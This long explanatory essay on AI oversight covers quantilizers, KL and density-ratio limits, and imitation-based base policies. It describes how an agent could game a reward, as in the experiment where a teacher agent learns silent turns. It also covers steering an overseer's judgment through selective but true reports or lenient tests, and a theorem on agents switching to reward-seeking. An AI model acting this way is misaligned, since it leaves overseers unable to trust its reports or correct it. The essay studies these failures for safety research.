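Choosing $q$ requires knowing the base rate, and Kosoy suggests asking the overseer for it. In one of Kosoy's later designs, the overseer regularly reports how likely she thinks the project is to eventually succeed, and the agent quantilizes its short-term behaviour with the overseer's policy as the base. The overseer's estimate of the chance that things will go wrong in the short term is then an upper limit on $\varepsilon$.

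A reader asked whether an agent limited to actions the overseer would take would be too restricted. Kosoy replied that safety required the restriction, but that "the support is not really the important part". Even if the overseer might take any action, some sequences of actions are so unlikely under the overseer's policy that a quantilizer would never follow them. This departs considerably from Kosoy's strict theory, because Premise 1 could now be true of every possible agent, and the protection would come entirely from the cap.

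An overseer who regularly misleads herself will probably report too low a rate of corruption, because corruption is hard to notice in one's own judgment. Independent experts could instead audit a sample of her judgments. If they check $n$ cases and find no corruption, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$, so it takes about 3,000 clean cases to establish a base rate under 0.001. Giving the agent more freedom requires proportionally more evidence. An agent with $q = 0.001$ needs a base rate of at most 0.00001 to stay within the same 1% bound, which takes about 300,000 clean cases to establish.

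The base rate also depends on the length of the period it covers. An overseer with a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted on any given day has a 31% chance of being corrupted within a year. Capping the probability for the whole year at ten times the base rate then guarantees nothing, because ten times 31% is more than 100%.

### Whole histories and gradual drift

People seldom lose their judgment in a single step. To cover slower changes, the cap has to apply to everything that happens, and not just to the next action. Let $P_\pi(h)$ be the probability of a complete history $h$ when the agent acts, and $P_\upsilon(h)$ its probability when the overseer acts alone. The Rényi divergence of order infinity is the logarithm of the largest density ratio:

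$$D_\infty(P_\pi \,\|\, P_\upsilon) = \ln \max_h \frac{P_\pi(h)}{P_\upsilon(h)}.$$

If this is at most $\ln 10$, then any property of a history is at most ten times as likely to hold with the agent as without it. That includes "by December, the overseer can no longer tell a good alloy from a bad one", however many small steps led there.

Kosoy proposed limiting the agent with a similar measure. If the overseer's own policy loses long-term value only slowly, a policy close enough to it can't lose value much faster. Kosoy saw this as a way to treat corruption, including gradual drift in the overseer's values, as a matter of degree, whereas her strict theory had to treat it as all or nothing. One of her conditions was that the corruption so far remains low, presumably because the policy of an overseer who is already confused is a poor one to stay close to.

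Kosoy has worked out the mathematics for environments with finitely many states. Her version compares the share of time that the agent and the base policy spend in each state, giving later times less weight. Suppose the state includes the overseer's frame of mind, and the overseer acting alone would spend 0.1% of the time with corrupted judgment. Capping the ratio at ten keeps that share to at most 1%. Kosoy also shows that a computer can find the best policy under such a penalty in polynomial time, so this is in principle not much harder than ordinary planning.

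Applying the cap separately to each step is far weaker because the allowed factors multiply. A cap of 2 per step allows a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, over 20 steps. Suppose the overseer makes 20 choices, each between two options she finds equally attractive. She would make any particular sequence about once in a million attempts, but an agent that doubles the probability of one option at each step could make that sequence every time. Over the thousands of items that a recommender system picks for one person, the allowed factor would be far larger.

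In an extreme example from Taylor, an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and runs them as a program. The base policy would make each trade half the time, but a long enough series could spell out the code of a dangerous AI.

Keeping the total factor to 10 over 20 steps would require a cap of about 1.12 per step. For a 500-word memo, the cap would be about 1.005 per word, so the agent could choose any word at most half a percent more often than the overseer would. The agent would do better to use the whole factor of 10 on one or two words that matter and copy the overseer everywhere else.

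A cap on each step is enough if the damage from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. With a cap of 2, the total expected damage is then at most twice the overseer's, however many steps there are. The laboratory overseer's case roughly fits this condition, because each verdict she hears too early carries a separate one-in-a-hundred risk. A series of arguments usually doesn't fit it, because an argument's effect on a reader depends on what she has already read.

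Drift is another difficulty, because an overseer's own mistakes partly cancel out, while an agent can choose ones that all push her the same way. Suppose a conversation has 100 remarks, and each raises or lowers her confidence in a plan by one point. If she makes both kinds equally often, her average drift is zero, and she typically ends up within about 10 points of where she started. An agent that may make each remark at most twice as often as she would can make only the remarks that raise her confidence, moving her by 100 points. If the cap instead lets it produce each whole conversation at most 10 times as often as she would, it can at best pick from the top tenth of conversations, which raise her confidence by about 18 points on average.

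Eighteen is much better than 100, but it is still much more than ten times zero. The bound $\varepsilon/q$ doesn't rule this out, because it holds only for costs that are never negative, and a push in the right direction is a negative cost. Carey's version of the theorem allows for hidden benefits. If an action's unmeasured effects can be as good as $+c$, the guarantee gets worse by up to $c(1-q)/q$, which is $9c$ for $q = 0.1$. This is because all the harm may lie in the top tenth of the overseer's actions, and the quantilizer drops the other nine tenths, whose benefits balanced it. A base rate of corruption therefore has to count how often the overseer ends up badly wrong in either direction, since her average error could be zero even when that rate is high.

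### What a limit on the average allows

Developers of language models usually measure distance from a base policy by KL divergence, which is the average of the log density ratio under the agent's own behaviour:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_\upsilon) = \sum_h P_\pi(h)\,\ln\frac{P_\pi(h)}{P_\upsilon(h)}.$$

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. An average can't exceed the largest value, so any agent with a density ratio of at most 10 also has a KL divergence of at most $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. A KL divergence within that limit doesn't guarantee a density ratio of at most 10, and the difference between the two bounds is large for rare events.

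Suppose again that the base rate is $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and let $p$ be the agent's probability of corrupting the overseer. The cheapest way for the agent to reach a given $p$ is to make all the corrupting histories more likely by one factor and all the others less likely by another. Its KL divergence is then

$$p \ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For $p = 0.432$, the first term is $0.432 \times \ln 432 = 2.62$ and the second is $0.568 \times \ln(0.568/0.999) = -0.32$. They add up to 2.30 nats, the whole budget. The agent can therefore corrupt the overseer about 43% of the time under a KL cap of $\ln 10$, compared with 1% under a cap of 10 on the density ratio.

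This happens because KL divergence uses only the logarithm of each ratio. Doing something 432 times as often adds 6.07 nats per occasion, less than three times as much as doing it ten times as often. The agent offsets some of this increase by behaving normally the rest of the time.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a different measure, the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between the density ratio and 1 under the base policy. Squaring gives large ratios more weight. The paper also applies the measure to how often a policy brings about each combination of state and action, whereas current language model training compares only the probabilities of actions. The following table sets the limit on each measure to the value that a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would reach, and shows the highest probability of corruption each limit allows.

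| Limit on the whole history | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| KL divergence at most ln 10 | 43% | 20% |

If an overseer became a thousand times more careful, she would be a thousand times safer under the density-ratio cap but only about twice as safe under the KL cap.

### How much a few bits of choice can buy

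A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ is roughly equivalent to a powerful optimiser that can only pick the best of ten reports drawn at random from the base policy. That choice takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. In general, the optimiser gets about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. A quantilizer with $q = 1/4$ is something like a human imitator together with a superintelligence that can send only two bits, enough to choose which of four drafts the imitator produces.

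Quantilizers thus resemble the old idea of keeping an AI safe by restricting its output, since both limit how much choice the AI has. Quantilizers also limit what it can choose from, although some people conclude that they add little to the older idea. Two bits sent to an engineer could mean anything the two sides had agreed on, but if the bits pick among four human drafts, the result is always a human draft, and how safe it is depends on the drafts.

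How far the best draft can move the overseer depends on how much the drafts vary. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the policy of drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If extreme rewards are about as rare as in a bell curve or rarer, any policy's average gain in reward satisfies

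$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of rewards under the base policy. Picking the best of 10 answers gains at most 1.7 times the spread, and picking the best of 1,000 gains at most 3.4 times. A hundred times as many drafts buys only twice the gain. No cleverer training method can beat this limit, because it follows from the base policy's distribution of rewards.

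The same mathematics applies if we replace the reward with the overseer's confidence in a plan. Suppose the reports she might write herself vary in their effect on her confidence, with a spread of 3 points. An agent that picked among ten such reports could then move her confidence by about 5 points on average, and one that picked among 1,000 could move it by about 10. That would matter if she were close to the threshold for approving the plan, but it would fall well short of controlling her judgment.

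Rare, drastic effects are much more sensitive to selection. If one report in a thousand corrupts the overseer and also earns the top score, the best of ten reports corrupts her 1% of the time, while the best of a thousand, which takes about ten bits of selection, does so 63% of the time. So the reassuring formula is a good guide to influence that comes in many small amounts, but not when a few texts have an enormous effect. Which case better describes human overseers is an empirical question.

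Bits also add up over repeated choices, so an agent that makes a new choice with $q = 0.1$ every day accumulates about 1,200 bits in a year. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* thinks that quantilizing is safe as long as the result resembles a slightly lucky human, but that repeating it many times could yield an unaligned intelligence that acts by "picking human-like behaviors that serve its purposes". An agent could shape its overseer this way with ordinary actions alone. The commenter adds that Kosoy's later design avoids the problem because the agent ranks its options using the human's estimate of success. This only helps while the human's estimates are sound.

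*Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that each extra bit of selection doubles the number of drafts the agent has to generate, so 20 bits take about a million drafts. Sampling from a language model also becomes riskier as the drafts get rarer, since an extraordinarily good plan might come from the model imitating a brilliant scientist or a deceptive AI posing as one. A commenter replied that the statistics of filtering probably matter less than whether the base policy was safe.

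### How closely training holds language models to a base model

Reinforcement learning can reach very unlikely answers without drawing a million drafts each time, because it changes the model's probabilities directly. In the usual setup, a developer subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. The best possible policy under this penalty gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

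$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability and $r(y)$ is the reward.

A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty on divergence. Suppose that an answer earns 1 if the overseer approves and 0 if she doesn't, and that $\beta$ is 0.05. Approved answers then become $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely relative to the others. If the reference model produced an answer she would approve only once in a million attempts, the fully trained model would produce one 99.8% of the time. Its divergence from the reference model would be 13.8 nats, and the penalty would be 0.69, which is less than the gain in reward. Actual training uses various reward scales and never reaches the exact optimum, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that such a penalty need not keep a model near its starting point.

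Earlier practice came closer to a real limit. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of an online textbook on training models with human feedback, describes a 2019 controller that raised $\beta$ when the divergence went above a target and lowered it when the divergence fell below. The modern version of TRL, a popular open-source training library, no longer includes this controller, and another open codebase, open-instruct, uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05.

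According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), all leading language models are KL-regularised to a base policy that purely predicts text. The paper also shows that this limit is unreliable when the base policy is itself a learned prediction. The claim about leading models doesn't specify how strong the regularisation is, and companies don't usually publish the coefficients for their best models.

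Some common limits compare the policy with its previous version rather than with a fixed base model. *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base* traces their history. Trust region policy optimisation (2015) and proximal policy optimisation (2017) restrict how much the policy changes in a single update. This keeps training stable, but small changes compound over many updates, just as small steps in a conversation do. If each update could make an answer 20% more likely, 50 updates could make it about 9,000 times more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (2024) has the same limit on each update and adds a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model.

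A commenter there suspects that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, keeping the model from producing gibberish but doing little to constrain its long-term plans. A model could then still write beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is that it should cheat. This is an intuition, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. A divergence of 2.3 nats over a 500-word memo averages less than 0.005 nats per word, and the agent could concentrate all of it in the one sentence that decides whether to mention the corrosion.

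Reinforcement learning does have some tendency to stay close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers. Both did about equally well at a new task, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The paper found that forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, and that among policies that solve the task, reinforcement learning tends towards those with the smallest divergence. The model learns from its own answers, so training mostly makes some of its existing answers more likely.

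This makes wild departures from the base model less likely, which helps prevent bizarre actions, but it protects an overseer's judgment less. Training favors the policy closest to the base model that earns the reward. If the reward is the overseer's approval, that policy might be one that leaves out bad news slightly more often than the base model did.

Nobody seems to train leading models as quantilizers. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the idea more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a researcher who works on risk-averse AI said in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter that how to train one is an open problem. Commenters on *Explained Simply* are more optimistic. They suggest sampling many answers from a language model that has had no reinforcement learning, scoring them, and picking at random from the best tenth, though one of them expects the results to be too poor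 to compete. The guarantee would then be relative to the language model, which learned from the writing of millions of people, including advertisers and propagandists. Its base rate of misleading an overseer could be much higher than the overseer's own.

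## Predicting what the overseer would do

All the limits described so far compare the agent with the overseer's own policy, but no agent has access to that policy. An agent has only a model of the overseer, learned from watching her or from reading what people like her have written, and it stays close to that model instead. Premise 3, that the agent can tell which actions are ordinary, therefore depends on how well the model predicts what she would do.

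A model can predict someone very well and still be a poor guide to what she would never do. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell give a tiny example of this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which fits the alloy laboratory. Suppose the overseer never leaves corrosion out of a report. After reading a thousand of her reports, a careful model still can't be sure of this, and gives an omission a probability of 0.001. If the agent copies the model exactly, then

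$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{overseer}\,\|\,\text{model}) \approx 0.001, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{model}) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{overseer}) = \infty.$$

The last value is infinite because the agent sometimes does something the overseer never does, which puts a zero in the denominator of the density ratio. One omission in a thousand reports may not matter much, but an agent with a KL budget of $\ln 10$ relative to the model could omit the corrosion 43% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the previous section.

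Imitation training penalises a model for giving a low probability to something the person did, but hardly penalises it for leaving a little probability on things she never does. That leftover probability matters for safety because a reward-seeking agent can find it and increase it.

### Why a careful imitator keeps odd possibilities open

Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell study whether even an ideal learner would leave anything worth exploiting. Their learner, known as Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that might be producing the person's actions. A program that is $\ell$ bits long starts with a probability of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations get more weight. The learner then raises the probability of the programs that predict best. Nobody could run this procedure, but it is a standard model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

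Suppose the learner has watched the overseer carry out 9,999 tests. One program on its list behaves as she does. Another behaves as she does until the ten-thousandth test, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both have made the same predictions so far, so the data can't have changed their relative probability. If the second program needs $\Delta$ extra bits of code, it is $2^{-\Delta}$ times as probable as the first. Every other program on the list has a similar counterpart, and the learner assigns these counterparts a combined probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$.

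The learner also has to allow for countless other changes of behaviour at the ten-thousandth test, but most take more code to describe and so get less weight. Seeking reward takes little code because a short program can search for the behaviour that earns it, even if that behaviour is intricate.

Someone who only sampled actions from this imitator would almost never see the switch. If $\Delta$ is 100, its probability could be as low as $10^{-30}$. But a reward-seeking agent can make the switch deliberately.

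### What the theorem says

The paper's main theorem concerns the moment when something unprecedented happens. From then on, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying within a fixed divergence of the imitator for the rest of the agent's life. Measured in bits, that divergence is at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the reward function, $E$ is the unprecedented event, and $d$ is a constant for the code that does the searching. The remaining term describes the targeted level of reward, $v$, multiplied by the probability $\xi$ that the imitator gave to the history so far. This term is the hardest to interpret, but a slightly lower target may make the product a simpler number.

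The bound makes no reference to the overseer, so it would be the same even if she would never take such actions.

With $\Delta = 100$, the switch adds at most 69 nats of divergence. Over a million words that is 0.00007 nats per word, which would be very hard to notice. Divergence adds up over time, so an agent that copies the imitator until the event occurs still has its whole budget for the switch. This works as long as the agent loses little reward by waiting.

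A tight KL budget helps only partly. With a budget of $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, the agent can't make the switch every time, but it could do so about 3.5% of the time. Capping the density ratio at 10 works far better here. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of $10^{-30}$, the capped agent makes it with a probability of at most $10^{-29}$. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on KL limits but a much weaker one against quantilizers. A quantilizer would still make the model's plainer errors, such as omitting the corrosion, and could make them ten times as often.

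The theorem is worrying only if earning nearly the maximum reward is dangerous. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that it often would be for a sufficiently advanced agent. When people send a reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that the goal was for the reward to be sent, and no observation can refute this. It then has an incentive to interfere with how it gets its reward. If the reward is an overseer's approval, corrupting her judgment would be one way to do that. The switch would not be dangerous in a task where only good work can earn the highest score.

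### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound either. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. A baby in its second month has simple new experiences all the time, but an adult's most recent new experience was probably harder to describe.

But there are always simple events that have not happened yet. The trillionth action is unprecedented when it occurs, and "the trillionth action" is a short description. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The safe KL budget would eventually grow more slowly than one such function, the logarithm of the logarithm, which in base 2 rises from 4.3 to 4.9 as the number of actions goes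 from a million to a billion.

Real learners are not Solomonoff inductors, and a neural network may assign no meaningful probability to a switch at the trillionth action. However, self-driving car companies have enormous datasets and still keep encountering road conditions that are missing from their data. Some researchers also think that neural networks generalise well because they roughly share Solomonoff induction's bias towards short programs. Researchers can test whether a real model leaves exploitable probability on simple behaviour.

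### The teacher who learned to say nothing

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* includes such a test. The agent played a teacher chatting with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

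The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty on divergence but couldn't find a good setting. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a network that received a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and trained it to maximize reward within that limit.

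With 20 nats, the teacher learned to produce silent turns. The student usually responded with silence, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Silent turns are so short that many fit into one conversation, and these scores added up. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. It used most of its 20 nats on the first few turns, because the base model predicts more silence once a transcript is full of it. With 10 nats, the teacher tried the same strategy with only moderate success.

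This teaching was worse than the base model's. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. Doubling the conversation's length halved the average divergence per token, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

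A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that its base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so they infer that the model overestimates how often people do this. That is plausible, but nobody counted how often real teachers do it. Text from the web also includes blank templates and broken formatting, so some of the predicted silence may accurately reflect such text.

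The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. Because silence is itself a simple behaviour, the result doesn't show that reward-seeking in general is simple enough for a language model to keep treating it as a possibility. It does show that an agent can incur a penalty once, when it starts a simple pattern, and then almost none for continuing it. A report writer that always recommended approval would be following a pattern about as simple as silence.

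In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen withdrew a related belief he had once taught to people new to AI alignment, that a little fine-tuning wouldn't move a language model far from being a safe simulator. He now thinks he failed to consider that a usefully superhuman model would need some understanding of which actions lead to which outcomes, and hence a degree of goal-directedness. His argument is about what makes a model useful, so it would apply even if the measured divergence were small.

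### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

As a remedy, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes using the pessimistic imitator from the travel agency experiment as the base policy that the AI stays close to. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability found in any of its plausible models of the person. The paper's motto for this approach is "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

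The proof that this works is short. Let $\upsilon(a \mid h)$ be the overseer's true probability of taking action $a$ after history $h$, and $\rho(a \mid h)$ the pessimistic imitator's. If her true policy is among the plausible models, the lowest probability can't be higher than hers, so $\rho(a \mid h) \le \upsilon(a \mid h)$ for every action. Dividing the agent's probability by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, and therefore

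$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{overseer}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator}).$$

An agent that stays within a budget relative to the imitator also stays within that budget relative to the overseer. The same argument works for a cap on the density ratio. In the laboratory, one of the plausible models is the overseer's true policy, which never omits the corrosion. The lowest probability that the plausible models assign to omitting it is zero, so an agent with any finite budget can never omit it.

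The drawback is that the agent, like the imitator, sometimes has to stop and ask for help. If the plausible models disagree completely, every action's lowest probability is zero and no policy is close to the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had proved that the cube of the imitator's probability of asking, summed over all time steps, is finite. The requests must therefore become rare, but their number can still grow without limit. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion.

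These requests would tend to come in situations that are unfamiliar to the AI and may be just as unfamiliar to the overseer. The guarantee also requires the list of plausible models to be long enough to include her true policy. If that policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, it starts with a probability of $2^{-1000}$, and the cutoff for plausibility has to be even lower. The models on a longer list disagree more often, which leads to more requests.

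Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. One could train several networks and use the lowest of their predictions, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. Networks trained on the same data could easily miss the same ones. The researchers also expect an agent limited in this way to be decently superhuman at best, because it must forgo strategies that a human would never use.

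Pessimism protects against unusual actions that the agent takes because its model mispredicts the overseer. It does little to prevent harm from actions that are ordinary. If the overseer sometimes puts the good news first, a perfect model of her will predict that, and the agent may do it too. In principle, one could tell the two failures apart by showing the overseer what the agent did. If the action came from a prediction error, she would probably recognise it as something she would never have done. But an agent that picks ordinary actions to serve its own purposes could pass that inspection at every step.

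### When the agent knows more than the overseer

Even with perfect prediction, it is unclear what the agent should predict. Suppose it has found a supplier's record showing that a batch of alloy came from a contaminated furnace. The overseer hasn't seen the record and would approve the batch, so an agent that does what she would do approves a batch it knows is bad.

The agent could instead do what the overseer would do if she knew about the furnace. It can fairly easily imagine her knowing one more fact, but the more it knows that she doesn't, the less this imagined overseer resembles the person it has watched. Nobody has seen her act on such knowledge, so her past behaviour fits many different guesses about what she would do.

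Kosoy gives a chess example of the same problem. Someone offers to bet a person $100 that they can't beat Garry Kasparov, and the person refuses. An AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell from the refusal whether the person was afraid of losing, didn't want the money or objected to playing chess. People's actions depend on their abilities as well as on what they want.

In 2018, Taylor, the former MIRI research fellow who proposed quantilizers, asked Kosoy why we should assume that an overseer avoids catastrophes and sometimes acts optimally. Taylor thought such an overseer would have to understand much of the AI's reasoning, including its picture of the world. Kosoy replied by pointing to the hidden reasoning that the diary is meant to record. In theory, the overseer could infer from the events alone how likely each line of thought is, but the computation is intractable. So even an overseer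 who takes over from a perfect imitation of herself can't recover the thinking behind its plan.

Taylor answered that this was only part of the problem, because the AI also changes the world around the overseer. If the overseer doesn't understand nuclear reactors, she can't be relied on to act sensibly while the AI is building one, regardless of what she would have done in her own office. Taylor considered explaining the plan in the diary essentially the same as making the AI transparent. Kosoy accepted that description, but found it interesting that nobody would have to add transparency separately, since an AI that copies the overseer's caution has to explain its plans anyway.

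Predicting what the overseer would do covers the decision to explain but not the content of the explanation. An overseer who knows nothing about reactors has never explained one, so the agent can't use a model of her to work out what a sound explanation in her style would contain. It has to supply the content from its own knowledge.

Kosoy's research agenda also suggests letting people learn from the AI. A human adviser normally advises a human operator, and the AI sometimes takes the adviser's place. It learns which advice is useful by seeing how the operator's behaviour changes. Kosoy warns that some advice might corrupt the operator, and wants the AI to learn from the humans which advice is safe. This would narrow the gap in knowledge, but the AI would choose what the operator learns and then treat the operator's later decisions as evidence of what the operator wants.

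## Selective emphasis: misleading with true statements

Kosoy's own counterexample to Premise 2 was an AI that gives the overseer only one side's arguments. A small worked example shows how far such an AI could shift the overseer's judgment while writing only reports she might have written herself.

### Ten findings and room for four

Suppose the overseer has to decide whether a factory should switch to the new alloy, and the agent has ten findings about this plan. Each of the five favourable findings doubles the odds that the plan is good, and each of the five unfavourable ones halves them. The overseer starts with odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. If she read all ten findings, the doublings and halvings would cancel out and leave her at 50%.

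But the report has room for only four findings, and the agent picks four favourable ones. Of the 210 ways to choose four findings out of ten, five include only favourable findings. If the overseer picked four at random, she would write a report with only favourable findings 2.4% of the time. The report is therefore ordinary, and every sentence in it is true.

The report's effect depends on how the overseer reads it. A naive reader takes the reported findings as a fair sample of the evidence, so four findings that each double her odds raise them from even to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. A sceptical reader allows for how the agent selected the findings. If she knows that it always reports its four most favourable findings, she learns only that at least four of the ten were favourable.

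How much that should move her depends on how often bad plans have four points in their favour. Suppose each finding is favourable with probability 2/3 if the plan is good and 1/3 if it is bad, which is one way to make a favourable finding double the odds. The sceptical reader's odds are then

$$\frac{P(\text{at least 4 of 10 favourable} \mid \text{good plan})}{P(\text{at least 4 of 10 favourable} \mid \text{bad plan})} = \frac{0.980}{0.441} \approx 2.2,$$

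or 69%. To her, the four findings together are worth about as much as one favourable finding from a fair sample. If the agent had twenty findings to choose from, she would move only from 50% to 52%, because almost every bad plan would have at least four points in its favour.

In this case 69% is still too high, since the evidence as a whole is balanced. But her confidence is right on average, because 69% of the plans that lead to such a report are good. The naive reader's confidence, however, hardly depends on the plan any more, which is corruption in the sense used here. With this agent, 70% of bad plans would leave the naive reader at least 80% confident, compared with 11% if the agent picked findings at random.

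The following table shows how often each reader would decide correctly if half of all plans were good. Each reader approves a plan if she thinks it is more likely good than bad, and tosses a coin at exactly 50%. The sceptical reader always assumes that the agent picked the most favourable findings.

| | Agent picks four findings at random | Agent picks the four most favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Naive reader | 74% | 60% |
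| Sceptical reader | 59% | 77% |

A one-sided report can be slightly more useful than a random one to a reader who knows it is one-sided. If an agent trying its best to support the plan can find only three favourable findings, that is strong evidence against the plan. A sceptical reader who sees three favourable findings and one unfavourable one concludes that the other six were also unfavourable, and their confidence in the plan falls to 6%, while a naive reader's rises to 80%.

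The table also shows that misplaced scepticism does about as much harm as misplaced trust. An overseer can't protect herself just by being suspicious of everything, because she needs to know how the agent chose what to tell her.

Capping the density ratio, as a quantilizer does, helps only somewhat. With a cap of 10, the agent could report four favourable findings at most 24% of the time. But a random choice gives three favourable findings and one unfavourable one also about 24% of the time, so the cap would still let the agent write a report like that in all the remaining cases. The naive reader would then be 83% confident in the plan on average, and no report would lean against it.

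### When scepticism forces disclosure

Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with sellers and buyers. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who earns more when the buyer buys more. He can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. The buyer knows the salesman wants to sell more and takes that into account. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium, when both sides respond sensibly to each other, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

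Economists call the reasoning behind this "unravelling". Suppose products come in ten equally common grades, and each seller can either prove his product's grade or stay silent. If everyone stayed silent, buyers would assume the average grade of 5.5, so sellers with grades 6 to 10 would do better to prove theirs. Buyers would then assume an average grade of 3 for the silent sellers, which gives those with grades 4 and 5 a reason to prove theirs too. This continues until every seller above the lowest grade has a reason to prove it, so buyers assume that any silent seller has the lowest grade.

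Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman can always disclose everything, so the report he chooses never leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. But a rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so they can't be too high in some cases unless they are too low in others. They must therefore always be the same as under full disclosure.

If overseers were in the buyer's position, an agent would gain nothing by leaving findings out. But Milgrom points out that the buyer in this model can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know."

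An overseer often can't verify this. Suppose the agent has one further test result half the time, and reports it only if it is favourable. When the agent stays silent, it has no result two-thirds of the time and an unfavourable one otherwise. A perfectly sceptical overseer whose estimate was 50% would then lower it to 44%, but seeing the unfavourable result would have lowered it to 33%. Her scepticism is correct on average, but the agent still gains by staying silent when the result is unfavourable.

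The overseer also has to know which conclusion the agent wants her to reach. A salesman always wants to sell more, but if she can't tell whether an AI wants the plan approved or rejected, she doesn't know whether to treat a missing finding as bad news or good news.

The third difficulty is that reports have limited space. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ facts out of $N$, as in the example above, where $k$ is 4 and $N$ is 10. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the $k$ most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. The buyer is not fooled on average, but he loses a lot of information. A plan with four favourable findings out of ten and a plan with ten out of ten lead to equally favourable reports. The sceptical reader is 69% confident in both, although the complete evidence would justify 20%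 confidence in the first and 99.9% in the second.

### Persuading a judge who makes no mistakes

Even a reader who knows exactly how a sender produced the evidence may do what the sender wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example. A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

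The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so she thinks an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100.

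Her beliefs are correct throughout. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, which averages out at the 30% she started with. The prosecutor can arrange her beliefs however he likes as long as this average stays the same, as Bayes' rule requires. He puts as many cases as possible exactly at her threshold. She reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, no better than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

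An AI that chooses how to test alloys could do the same. Suppose 30% of candidate alloys are sound and the overseer approves any alloy that is at least 50% likely to be sound. If the AI chooses a lenient test that all the sound alloys and three out of seven weak ones pass, she approves 60% of the alloys, and half of those are weak. Lenient tests are common, so choosing one could easily be an ordinary action.

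This isn't corruption as defined here, because her judgment of each alloy is as accurate as the test allows. But the agent has doubled the number of approvals without misleading her. So even if Premise 2 holds for such an overseer, she could still have little control over what she approves.

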